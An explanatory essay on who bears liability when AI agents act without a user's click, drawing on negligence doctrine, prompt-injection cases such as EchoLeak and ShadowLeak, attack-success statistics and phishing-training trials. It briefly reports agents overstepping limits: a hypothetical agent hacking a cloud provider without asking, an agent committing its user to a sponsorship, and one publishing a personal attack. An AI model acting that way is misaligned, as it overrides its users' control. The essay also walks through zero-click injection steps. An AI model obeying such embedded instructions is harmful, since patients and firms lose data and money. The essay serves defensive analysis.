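# Who Bears Responsibility When Automation Removes the User's Decision Point

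## The user's decision and why the law relies on it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending mail or making purchases, as well as producing text. Offices now use agents to read their email, documents and web pages, and a stranger who hides instructions in that material can sometimes make the agent do harm. In older kinds of computer fraud, the argument over who bears the loss usually starts from something a person did, such as clicking a link or approving a payment. That act is a decision point, a moment when a person can see what is about to happen and stop it. An agent can do the same damage without a decision point, which makes it much less clear who should pay and why.

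### The parties and the legal terms

Lawyers and engineers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and a working group from the country's legal community, describes an agent as a system that plans, decides and acts with some independence over several steps towards a goal the user sets. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) contrasts agents with chatbots. A user who asks a chatbot to draft an email still decides whether to send it, but a user who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight may end up with a ticket because the agent has searched, compared and paid without asking anything further.

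The vendor is the company that builds or supplies the agent or the model inside it. IMDA's group splits this role into four, since different firms may supply the model, the tools, the platform and the finished system. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use and decides what data and tools it can access. The user is the person on whose behalf the agent acts. People outside these roles can also be harmed, for instance when an agent leaks their data.

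In common-law countries, the usual claim for careless harm is negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others), that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind courts compensate. Breach depends on how the defendant acted. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), one of the state's standard jury instructions, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the same situation.

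Comparative fault divides damages according to each party's share of the blame, so a careless claimant recovers less. Under the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), the claimant's own percentage is deducted from the award. A claimant who lost $400,000 and bears 25% of the responsibility recovers $300,000. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, the same claimant would recover nothing, as Edelman explains in *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?* (2007). Edelman also finds at least two methods of working out the percentages, with radically different results, so a figure like 25% depends on the method used. English lawyers still use the term "contributory negligence", but it is now a partial defence. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes a non-binding statement on AI harms, issued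 in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, which says that contributory negligence can reduce liability but never extinguish it.

Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. Its best-known form is product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product. The user's conduct still matters, because the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2024) reduces the damages of a claimant who negligently used or misused the product.

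### What a click does in law

A user's click or approval matters in law for four reasons. It shows consent or authority, it is an act that can be examined for fault, it can count as an intervening cause that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability, and it is the moment at which a warning can work. Separate bodies of rules govern these functions, but an ordinary phishing email, which impersonates someone trustworthy to get money or passwords, involves all four. Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm receives what looks like a supplier's invoice with new bank details and approves the payment, which sends money the firm was holding for a client to a criminal. The company that filters the firm's mail had carelessly let the message through.

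The law relies on the user's decision partly because the user has authority to make it. When a criminal tricks a firm's bookkeeper into ordering a payment, the bank receives the order from someone the firm put in charge of payments. The bank took no part in the deception and can usually treat the payment as the firm's own, though some countries' payment rules now make banks bear part of such losses.

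A court can also examine the approval for fault by asking whether a careful bookkeeper would have noticed the odd address or phoned the supplier. If the firm sues the filtering company, the bookkeeper's carelessness reduces what the firm recovers. If the client sues the firm, the same carelessness can make the firm vicariously liable, because employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work. Vicarious liability requires a human wrongdoer. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises the UK taskforce's view that an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who acts wrongfully while using AI, but that nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI itself, which is not a legal person.

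An intervening cause is a later act that comes between someone's carelessness and the harm. If it is surprising enough, it becomes a superseding cause and relieves the earlier wrongdoer of all responsibility. Suppose the client sues the filtering company, which replies that the bookkeeper's approval was the real cause. Under the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the company would have to prove that the approval came after its own mistake, that a reasonable person would consider the approval highly unusual or extraordinary, that the company had no reason to expect it, and that the harm differed in kind from what one would expect the mistake to cause. Falling for a convincing invoice meets only the timing condition, since firms buy mail filters because their staff fall for such things.

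Blaming the person who clicked is therefore weaker than it sounds as a complete defence, though it might be stronger if, for example, a bookkeeper paid after the real supplier had phoned to warn of the fraud. The criminal's act is also an intervening cause. Under the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a later crime relieves the careless company of responsibility only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to exploit the situation in this way. A business that sells fraud protection will struggle to prove that it could not have foreseen this.

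Before the money leaves the account, the bank's payment screen can warn the bookkeeper to confirm new account details by telephone. IMDA's group accepts that warning end users is one way to show reasonable care. Ignoring a warning can also count against the user, since the UK taskforce gives failure to follow warnings as an example of contributory negligence. But giving users a chance to check does not always protect the company. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports a German ruling of June 2026 that held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves.

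### The clinic: an invented example

A clinic with 60 staff uses an AI agent to summarise incoming mail each morning. A stranger sends the clinic an email containing hidden instructions. The agent follows them and sends patient records to an outside address. Nobody at the clinic opened the email. The loss is $400,000. In a second version, the agent pays a false invoice for $90,000.

Here the clinic is the deployer, its staff are the users, and the patients are third parties. Security researchers call the method indirect prompt injection, in which an agent reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. It is also a zero-click attack, which succeeds without the victim opening, clicking or approving anything. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, named EchoLeak, that made such an attack possible. The invoice version is nearly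 the same as the phishing case, except that no bookkeeper is involved.

### Three degrees of removal

Agents differ in how much they leave for their users to do, and engineers have long graded machines on this basis. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea machines remotely. For agents, it adopts a scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, which is based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the operator end of the scale as one where the agent does nothing until a person invokes it. At the observer end, the user can only monitor the agent.

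To decide who bears a loss, it is enough to ask whether the user approves each act, sets a task and leaves the steps to the agent, or has an agent that acts on its own schedule. These three cases do not exactly match the roles on Feng's scale. There, the agent consults an "approver" only when it is stuck or reaches a risky step, so the user neither sees nor approves its other acts.

Suppose first that the clinic's assistant could only prepare outgoing messages, and a receptionist had to press send. The user's decision would still serve all four functions. Pressing send authorises that message. A court can ask whether a careful receptionist would have noticed patient records going to an unknown address, because the screen shows the address and the attachment, though not the hidden instructions. A careless click would rarely relieve the vendor of all liability, for the reasons that applied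 to the bookkeeper, but it could reduce what the clinic recovers. The vendor can also put a warning about that particular message next to the button. Yao classes this step-by-step control as the use of a tool and leaves it to the ordinary rules on defective products and missing warnings. Much of this depends on whether the receptionist actually checks the messages. Feng and colleagues list the prevention of "meaningless approvals" as an open question for agents that ask permission.

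Suppose the office manager tells the assistant to deal with the morning's mail, and the assistant chooses the steps. The manager has consented to the task, but not clearly to everything the assistant does to carry it out. Yao discusses a similar case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. A man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. For Yao, the crucial question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan the man shared or a means the agent chose without consulting him. In the clinic, "deal with the mail" might well cover paying an invoice, but no sensible reading of it covers sending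 patient records to a stranger.

Fault becomes harder to attribute to the user. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that negligence fits users of agents badly because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt and the user cannot foresee them all, but this probably overstates the difficulty. As some of IMDA's group pointed out, courts generally require a defendant to foresee the type of harm, not how it comes about, and a leak is a foreseeable type of harm when software can both read patient records and send mail. The bigger problem is that the manager who typed the request may not have known what the assistant could access, while whoever connected it to the records knew or should have known.

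The manager's request hardly counts as an intervening cause, because the vendor sold the assistant to handle mail. The remaining complaint is that the manager failed to step in later. The UK taskforce gives failing to intervene "when errors first emerged" as a possible ground for reducing damages, which makes sense only if the user could see the errors.

The manager can still get a warning before the task starts, but only a general one. IMDA's group found it difficult to say which specific risks a vendor should name when people can use an agent for almost anything. Telling the agent to stop and ask is not a reliable substitute, because the user gets to decide only if the agent does stop. In the group's hypothetical, a user called Alice includes in every task an instruction to check with her before high-impact actions. She wants a place in a class that opens at midnight, but the document with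 her details is offline. The agent recognises that hacking the cloud provider would be a high-impact action, reasons that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, and goes ahead without asking her.

The clinic's assistant in the original example acts on its own schedule, as do some personal agents already in use. Yao describes OpenClaw, which runs on scheduled "heartbeats" and sends messages for its user across several platforms. No user does anything on the morning of the loss, so the only consent is the standing permission the clinic gave when it switched the assistant on. That permission covers summarising mail but not mailing out records. Whether it covers the $90,000 invoice depends on what payment powers the clinic granted.

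No employee was careless that morning either, so a patient who sues cannot hold the clinic liable for a receptionist's mistake. The patient has to show that the clinic was careless in setting up the assistant or that the vendor was careless in building it, and there may be plenty of such carelessness. In another of Yao's cases, from February 2026, the operator of a coding agent reportedly let it publish blog posts without review, and it published a personal attack on a software maintainer after its code was rejected. If the operator was at fault, it was for letting the agent publish without review, not for any decision about that post.

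*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that when software acts without a user's click and its design keeps staff from seeing what it does, the vendor cannot blame them for failing to intervene. Their failure is a foreseeable result of the design, so it cannot be a superseding cause. This is a scholarly argument, not a court's holding, but it follows easily from the foreseeability test in the California instructions. The agent's own "choice" is also unlikely to count as a superseding cause in place of the user's. According to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the UK taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose limited autonomy courts do not usually treat as breaking the chain of causation. California's AB 316, as Yao notes, bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a standalone defence.

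The law is less settled on how the criminal's act affects liability. Pinsent Masons quotes the taskforce as thinking it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer is liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The taskforce also thinks liability is unlikely when a bad actor misuses the AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. The clinic's case fits both descriptions, which suggest opposite outcomes. The result probably depends on the exception for preventable misuse, and therefore on what precautions the vendor and the clinic should have taken.

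In California, a vendor faces a further difficulty if the claim is that the assistant's design was defective. In *Collins v. Navistar*, which the Judicial Council cites, someone threw concrete at a truck's windshield. An appeals court held that the superseding-crime instruction made no sense for the design-defect claim, partly because the thrower was not exploiting the windshield's design. A vendor could try to distinguish the case because the sender of hidden instructions is exploiting the assistant's design.

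At this degree of automation, warnings reach only the people who set up the assistant. A vendor can tell them that text in an email may steer the assistant, and they may then cut off its access to patient records. But a warning about this particular email cannot help, because nobody will read it before the records are gone.

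## How an agent comes to act on a message nobody opened

The clinic's assistant reads a stranger's email to summarise it and ends up following the email's instructions. This happens because of how a language model, the part of an agent that reads and writes text, handles its input. For each task, the agent's software combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any emails or documents involved into one long text, called the prompt. The model then repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything in the prompt. No step in this process separates the instructions the model should follow from the material it should work on.

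David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, compares the flaw with an older one. In SQL injection, a website visitor types database commands into a field, such as the box for a surname, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this completely by passing the visitor's text to the database in a form that it can never run as a command. This works because a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model handles both as tokens. Developers can train a model to give some instructions priority, label outsiders' text as data, or scan for suspicious passages. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, accepts that such measures can make attacks harder, but points out that they all try to impose a distinction between commands and data that the underlying technology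 does not make.

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if an outsider can trick it into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. The stranger who writes to the clinic cannot open patient records, but the assistant can. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

A confused assistant can still be harmless if it has nothing to leak or no way to leak it. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the three things a data thief needs an agent to have: access to private data, exposure to outsiders' content, and a way to send data out. The stranger would get nothing of value if the clinic's assistant could not see patient records, and could not reach it with instructions if it read only notes written by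 staff. An ordinary mailbox supplies all three. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, makes this point with an email agent much like the clinic's. The false invoice can work without access to private data, because an agent only has to read strangers' mail and be able to make payments to lose money.

### EchoLeak, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product with the EchoLeak flaw, answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's mail, documents and chats. The firm Aim Security found the flaw and, according to Willison, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Somebody had a chance to stop the attack at each stage, but the employee had almost no chance to do so.

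An email arrived from outside the organisation. The recipient did not need to open it. The only defence at this stage was a mail filter, and a filter that looks for malicious attachments is unlikely to catch a message whose dangerous part is ordinary prose. Microsoft or another supplier could have improved the filter, or the organisation could have chosen a stricter one, but neither change would have reliably solved the problem.

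Later, an employee asked Copilot a business question. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with other material for its answer. The employee's question was the nearest thing to a decision point in the sequence, but the employee made no decision about the email. Microsoft could have kept outsiders' mail apart from internal files. The organisation could have narrowed what Copilot could search, but it would have needed a reason to distrust the default settings. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk.

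Copilot then followed the instructions in the email. Microsoft had anticipated such attacks and built a classifier (a program that sorts text into safe and suspect) to catch them, along with controls on links and outside content. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the flaw, found that the attack got past all of these. Only Microsoft could have strengthened these safeguards. In a lawsuit, their existence would be evidence both that Microsoft took precautions and that it foresaw the danger.

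Finally, Copilot placed the information it had collected in a web request that the attacker could observe. The employee saw no outgoing message and no button to press. Microsoft decided which outside addresses Copilot's answers could contact, so it was again the party best placed to stop the data from leaving.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product, from February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link. The user still had to click the link before any data left, but the data in it was invisible, so the click was hardly an informed choice. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. About six months later, Aim reported an attack that required no click.

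Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and they had no announcement to act on during the months between report and repair. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in an assessment included in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. The ratings differ on whether the damage spreads beyond Copilot and whether an attacker could also alter data, but both list the attack as requiring no user interaction.

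### Later disclosures

Researchers soon found similar problems elsewhere. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which can search the web and a user's Gmail account to compile a report. An email with hidden instructions could make Deep Research search for sensitive messages and send them to an outside web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's security logs might show no trace of it. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it by early August.

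In 2026 attention moved to agent-operated browsers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has explained that these are hard to defend because any web page, embedded document or advertisement may contain instructions, and the agent can fill in forms, click buttons and download files. The security firm Zenity demonstrated zero-click attacks on Claude and on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, using emails and posts on X. According to Security Arsenal's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection Hijacks Claude and ChatGPT Atlas* (2026), Zenity had told both companies by early 2026 and neither had shipped a fix by August. Security Arsenal sells security testing, so it stands to gain from alarm about such attacks.

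EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and Zenity's attacks were all demonstrations by researchers. Microsoft reported no affected customers, ShadowLeak has no known victims, and Security Arsenal found no public confirmation that criminals were using Zenity's methods at scale. This is somewhat reassuring, but less than it would be for an ordinary break-in, because a company whose data left through a vendor's servers may have no record of the theft and would depend on the vendor's logs to discover it. The lack of a record would also hurt the clinic in court, where it must prove that the flaw caused its loss.

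### How often attacks succeed

AI laboratories publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives unusually full figures on prompt injection. One test used a fixed set of 1,804 attacks, which the security firm Gray Swan had selected from public competitions, across 37 scenarios involving harm such as data theft and unwanted payments. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and in 1.0% with 15 attempts. With 15 attempts, they succeeded in 9.2% of cases against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and in 24% to 53% of cases against most others. The Claude models were tested without their special defences against prompt injection, and the other companies' models may or may not have had such defences switched on.

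Fixed collections of attacks make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker can invent new ones. Anthropic therefore also reports tests against stronger attackers. In the coding and computer-use tests below, Gray Swan's automated attacker had trained on the same scenarios used in the test. The browser attacks were written against an older Claude model and then reused.

| Fable 5.1's task | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no added defences | Successful attempts, with defences | Scenarios broken at least once, no added defences | Scenarios broken at least once, with defences |
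|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The defences in the first three rows are probes that inspect incoming content before the model acts on it. For browsing, Anthropic also added a classifier that blocks dangerous actions in the model's output.

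Anthropic argues that the poor coding results overstate the everyday danger, since real attackers can rarely practise on their target and risk detection with each attempt. How Anthropic routes flagged requests matters more for responsibility. When a safety filter flags a request as related to hacking, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every success by the stronger coding attacker came through that older model, and no attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A customer who chose the newest model for its resistance to attack could therefore be relying on an older one because of a routing rule the vendor wrote.

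The scores also depend heavily on the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attackers with 15 attempts beat Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Fable 5.1 card gives 4.8% for Opus 5. By then Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results, and Opus 5 had not become easier to fool.

New models don't always resist prompt injection better than their predecessors. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection, and noted comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Fable 5.1 then matched or beat Fable 5 on each of Anthropic's tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model's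 results were similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but that it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

### Why a low rate can still mean a likely loss

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that attempts are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)^n

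If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one success is enough to get the patient records.

Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against that older model of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula would predict about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. It overestimates the risk probably because some scenarios are very hard to break, so repeating attempts on them adds little, while others break quickly. The risk still rises substantially with repetition. In the computer-use test, only two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, but they broke two of the 14 scenarios.

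One in seven is a large improvement over Claude Opus 4.6's results in a similar test. VentureBeat reported figures from February 2026 showing that an attacker succeeded by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time, and 57.1% of the time with safeguards on.

A criminal could send one email to each of a thousand clinics instead of 200 to the same clinic. This costs about as little, and no single clinic would see a run of failed attempts. If each assistant had an independent 0.1% chance of obeying, the sender would expect one success. But many of those clinics may run the same model with the same settings, so an email that works on one could work on most of them. In its Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic warns that one email could compromise every agent that summarises it. The losses would then occur together, and the vendor may be the only party able to see the pattern while it is happening.

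### Whether anyone can eliminate the flaw

David C sees a "good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers can fix SQL injection. He advises organisations that cannot tolerate the remaining risk to consider whether a language model suits the job at all, and to beware of any product that claims to "stop" such attacks. OpenAI similarly admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's article on Opus 5.

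The same article makes the best case for optimism. With Anthropic's defences in place, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. That is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence, and criminals do not choose their attacks at random. In Anthropic's later browser test, one attack got past the full defences of Fable 5, again after the system had handed the request to Opus 4.8. When Anthropic had earlier cut the attack success rate against its browser agent to 1%, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described the figure as a "meaningful risk" and not a solved problem.

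Part of the difficulty is that robustness tests become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models scored too well on the commonly used tests for the results to reveal much. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find new weaknesses before release. This should make successful attacks rarer, but it cannot show that none will succeed. Vendors therefore sell agents knowing that some attacks will get through, and whether that is careless depends on what else they do to protect customers.

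SQL injection is a discouraging precedent even though it could be fixed. David C recalls that attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites, and that safer defaults made the flaw rare only after a decade of breaches.

### Designs that limit the damage

If some attacks will always succeed, designers should also consider what a fooled agent can do. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance recommends building systems so that successful manipulation does limited harm. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes probabilistic from deterministic controls. Probabilistic controls, such as classifiers, catch most attacks but miss some. Deterministic controls are fixed rules outside the model, such as a block on contacting unknown addresses, and the wording of an email cannot override them.

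David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes content from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger cannot open the clinic's patient records, so the assistant could not open them while reading a stranger's mail. It could still produce the morning summary, but it could not give the kind of help that makes an assistant worth paying for, such as checking a patient's next appointment and drafting a reply to a question about it.

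The Forum's brief suggests removing at least one part of Willison's trifecta by letting an email agent read only mail from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients. Each restriction would have protected the clinic's records to some degree. But new patients are not yet trusted senders, and the clinic would have to update its list of approved recipients whenever it referred someone to a new specialist. The brief also discusses permissions that an agent receives for one task and loses right after, but says these fit badly with recurring jobs such as updating a calendar from the inbox each day.

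An assistant that only summarises mail has no need to send it, but removing that power may not stop it from leaking data. In EchoLeak, Copilot could leak data through a web request, without sending an email. A clinic that switched off outgoing mail might reasonably believe it had prevented leaks. Only the vendor is likely to know about the other routes and be able to close them, for example with the systems the Forum describes that stop an agent from automatically fetching web addresses that are not already publicly indexed.

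More ambitious designs try to keep outsiders' content from steering the agent at all. One of them, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted language. Separate software runs the program, tracks where all the data came from, and checks each action against security rules. If the office manager asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the program contains steps for reading and summarising, and text in an email cannot add a step that sends records away. Microsoft's FIDES also controls where information may flow. These designs give a guarantee that a classifier cannot, but somebody has to write the rules, and the designs suit tasks whose steps are clear in advance. A request such as "deal with whatever these emails ask for" lets the emails determine the steps, which these designs are meant to prevent.

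The $90,000 invoice would be harder to stop than the leak. If the clinic has told its assistant to pay suppliers' bills, payment is already a permitted step, and a false account number changes only the data used in that step. Tracking where the number came from helps only if a rule forbids payments to account details that arrived by email. Such a rule would also delay payments to honest suppliers who change banks, unless staff confirmed the new details by telephone. The clinic would then be paying staff to do part of the work it bought the assistant to do.

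## What security training changes, and what it cannot

Employers were training staff not to click on malicious links long before offices had AI agents. In annual awareness training, every employee takes a course, usually a set of online videos and quizzes. In embedded phishing training, the employer sends staff a simulated phishing email, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake and how to avoid it. Staff who do not click see no training that month.

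Employers provide security training partly because others expect it of them. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, note that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires healthcare organisations to give security awareness training. They report that the EU's data protection law and the payment card industry's security standard encourage or require similar training, and that the international security standard ISO 27001 calls for it too. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, add that employers train staff to satisfy insurance guidelines, and that the US health department recommends monthly phishing simulations for medium and large healthcare organisations.

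After a loss, an employer can also use its training records to argue that it took reasonable care and that the employee who clicked should have known better. Both arguments are much stronger if the training works.

### The UC San Diego Health trial

The most detailed evidence comes from UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. In 2023 it sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, using ten different emails. It randomly assigned the staff to five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw training, either as a page to read or as an interactive set of questions. The training either gave general advice or explained the particular email that had fooled them.

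All staff had to take the annual course, so Ho and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison. They instead compared staff by how long ago they had taken it, reasoning that people forget, so recent trainees should do better. They found no significant relationship. Staff who had finished the course within the past month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for over a year. Earlier studies of quiz scores would predict a benefit that fades over a few months, and this result counts against that. The comparison would not detect a small benefit that never faded.

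Embedded training helped only a little. The trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, which UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* rounds to 2%. In relative terms, trained staff were 9.5% less likely to click. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of all recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. The table shows the click rate for six of the ten emails.

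| Subject of the simulated email | Control group | Four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7% to 7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

Training made the biggest relative difference to an email that fooled few people anyway, and almost no difference to the one that fooled the most. About 10% of staff clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the end of the eighth.

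The effect is probably weak partly because few people read the training. Staff closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of sessions, depending on the type of training, and completed only 24% of sessions overall. Those who had completed an interactive session were 19% less likely, in relative terms, to fail later tests than those who had received interactive training without completing it. But staff chose whether to finish, so the comparison was not randomised, and Ho and colleagues warn that the finishers may simply have been more careful people.

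They also point out that staff who chose to finish the reading pages did no better than those who didn't, which suggests that the interactive training itself did some good. But this does not rule out selection. The interactive sessions required an answer to every question and fewer people finished them, so those who did may have been more conscientious than those who scrolled down a page and pressed a button.

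A better test is to require the interactive exercises, as Rozema and Davis did for one group of employees at a US financial technology firm. Of the 12,511 employees who completed their study, about 6,000 took a video course with a quiz, about 6,000 took the same course plus the exercises, and 462 had no training until after the study. Each then received one simulated phishing email. Neither form of training had a significant effect on clicking or on reporting the email to the security team.

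The control group in this trial had only 462 people. At click rates of around 10%, that gives a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as San Diego's. The comparison between the two courses had 6,000 people on each side and would very probably have detected a 19% relative improvement from the exercises. An earlier poster from the project, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, covered about 4,000 employees and attributed a 37% increase in reporting to interactive training, but the effect on reporting was not significant in the full sample.

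### Earlier trials

Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (*Going Spear Phishing*, 2014) sent three fake emails to 1,359 employees of an organisation based in Washington, DC. Among those who clicked on the first email, 34% of the trained staff and 36% of the control group clicked on the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some employees told the help desk that they had closed the training page because they thought it was part of the attack.

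One trial found that training increased clicks on simulated phishing emails. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. The company showed half of them a training page whenever they fell for a simulated email, but did not make them read it. That half clicked 3,593 times, 16% more than the other half, which clicked 3,087 times. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Perhaps they thought the page had blocked a real attack, but only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative.

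*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) examined which part of embedded training makes it effective. The study sent 4,554 employees three fake emails over about six weeks. After failing a test, some employees saw a training page. Others received only an email, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. The control group received no feedback. Among employees who failed at least once, 7.9% of the control group entered login details on all three fake websites, compared with 0.7% of those shown the training page and 1.5% of those sent only the warning email.

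The warning email significantly reduced clicks, but the training page did not. The email didn't teach people how to spot a fake, so it seems to have helped by reminding them that fakes exist. Compulsory training for people who had failed twice did not significantly improve their results.

### Whether a control group explains the favourable result

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, report a much better outcome. During 2024 they sent over 13,000 simulated emails to more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies in the same European group. Anyone who fell for one had to finish a short course before going back to work. The share of emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. They report this as a 52% relative reduction in susceptibility; the absolute fall was 4.3 percentage points.

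The researchers had no untrained group, and the emails varied over the year. No employee received the same one twice, and the emails' success rates ranged from zero to 36%, so a run of easier emails towards the end could have produced the same fall. In Caputo's trial, the overall click rate dropped from 60% on the first email to 32% on the second, a relative fall of 47%. Without a control group, that would have looked like a large effect of training. Caputo and colleagues attribute the drop to the emails, because the first seemed to come from inside the organisation and the second from outside.

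Tóth and colleagues also write that employees who failed a test and took the follow-up course were 70% less likely to repeat the mistake. But they measured only how many of the people who fell for one email fell for another, and about 70% did not. In the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, 69% of the people who clicked once never clicked again, even though half the participants had no training page.

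The results may also differ because the companies in Tóth's study made the follow-up course compulsory, while the 15-month trial did not. However, compulsory training had no significant effect in Rozema and Davis's trial, so the missing control group probably explains much of the difference.

Trials that measure what a training page adds to a phishing test may understate what the whole programme achieves. If reminders are what works, a year of frequent tests with immediate feedback supplies plenty of them. Some control groups also received a kind of reminder. Caputo's team told people that they had clicked on a phishing email, and the San Diego control group saw a suspicious error page.

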